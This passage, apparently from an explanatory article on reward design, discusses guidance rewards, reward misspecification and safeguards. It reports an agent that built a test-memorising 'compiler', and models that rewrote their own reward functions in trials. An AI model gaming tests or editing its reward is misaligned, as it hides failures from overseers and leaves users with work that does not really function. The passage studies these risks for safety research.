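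This gap measures incompetence as well as cheating, because a weak agent may fail to make its features work together even when it isn't cheating. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning can make a model cheat more, but it does show that greater ability can bring the measured objective closer to the real one.

The benchmark also includes an outer loop that decides which version of a program to improve. More search did not close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. They also grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the tests.

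*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviews two studies on reward hacking and calls them a "consistent weak positive signal". In one of them, models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on later rewrote their own reward functions, but in less than 1 per cent of trials. The review regards it as settled that models can do such things, but uncertain how often they would under natural conditions.

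### Should an agent have a different goal?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Deliberately giving an agent a goal its designer doesn't share may seem to create this problem.

One argument for a separate guidance reward is that the reward matters to the designer only because of the behaviour it leads to. On the line, the depth-1 agent with position bonuses eats more than three times as often as the one that shares the designer's goal. If the agent's limits are known and fixed, the designer can test the exact combination that will be used, and has no reason to prefer a reward that matches the designer's goal but produces worse results.

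Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a formal argument for relying on limits to an agent's capability. They consider a designer whose written objective scores outcomes and is slightly wrong. In the environments they study, a highly capable agent maximising an unrelated reward produces far worse results than acting with no knowledge of the world or the objective, because a capable agent can change far more than random actions do. They prove that under these conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what is wanted. With the right limit on its capability, the same agent produces valuable results.

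The same theorem also supports the opposing argument. A guidance reward such as the one on the line is good only because the agent is too weak to pursue it fully, and the agent's limits can change without anyone deciding to change them. Faster hardware lets a planner with a fixed time limit search more deeply, and an agent that keeps learning may outgrow the inexperience its reward compensated for. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that the likelihood and severity of such failures grow with an AI system's capabilities.

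Giving the agent the objective reward can also be unsafe, because the objective itself may be incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) gives conditions under which indefinitely optimising an objective that omits some of the things a person values makes that person's situation arbitrarily bad. A guidance reward adds a second possible error, because it may fail to make the agent serve the objective.

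As an agent approaches optimal behaviour, the benefit of a guidance reward disappears and the possible harm grows. Giving an agent a goal that differs from the designer's is therefore reasonable if the agent will stay limited, but hazardous if it will improve, unless the designer replaces the reward in time.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to keep adapting the reward while the agent is in use, as PGRD and LIRPG do. Gupta and colleagues' results with bad hints are the most direct evidence that an outer loop can remove a harmful reward. Zhuang's model also supports revision, since a person can end up better off by updating an incomplete objective over time.

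But adaptation begins only after the agent's behaviour has got worse, and needs some good behaviour to learn from. In the example of PGRD on the line, the agent at position 2 eats 31 per cent of the time because its choices are quite random. If τ, which controls this randomness, is 20 instead of 1, the agent eats about once in 900 steps. Until it eats, it receives no objective reward, so its guidance reward doesn't change. The designer must also be able to measure the objective wherever the agent is working.

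A designer could instead choose a reward that works for many agents. Booth and colleagues define the optimal reward for a distribution of learners and settings as the one with the highest average score across them. The search for this reward would sample both an agent and an environment for each simulated lifetime. They did not train a reward this way, so the evidence is indirect. A meta-learned reward has trained a kind of learner it was not designed for, but the near-zero correlations between settings suggest that a shared reward may often be much worse than one made for each agent.

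The method would give sensible results on the line. Averaged over planning depths 1 to 4, the objective reward yields 0.24 meals per step, the original guidance reward 0.08, and the version with halved bonuses 0.17. The search would therefore reject both guidance rewards, and would choose the potential-based version, at 0.33, if the reward space included it. However, a designer can average only over agents that are available to test, and the most dangerous upgrade may be to an agent that doesn't exist yet.

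The third proposal is to fade the added reward so that the agent eventually pursues only the objective. This suits agents whose limitations go away with experience. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that an agent catches up with an ideal learner in a reasonable time if it gets a bonus for rarely tried actions and the bonus shrinks with each try.

Fading the reward doesn't suit a permanent limit, such as the bird's lack of memory. It would also slow the depth-1 agent on the line from three steps per meal back to ten. A partly faded reward isn't always safer than the full one, because agents with depths of 2 and 3 still never eat when the bonuses are halved. For such agents, the designer would do better to change the reward based on a measured change in the agent than on the passage of time.
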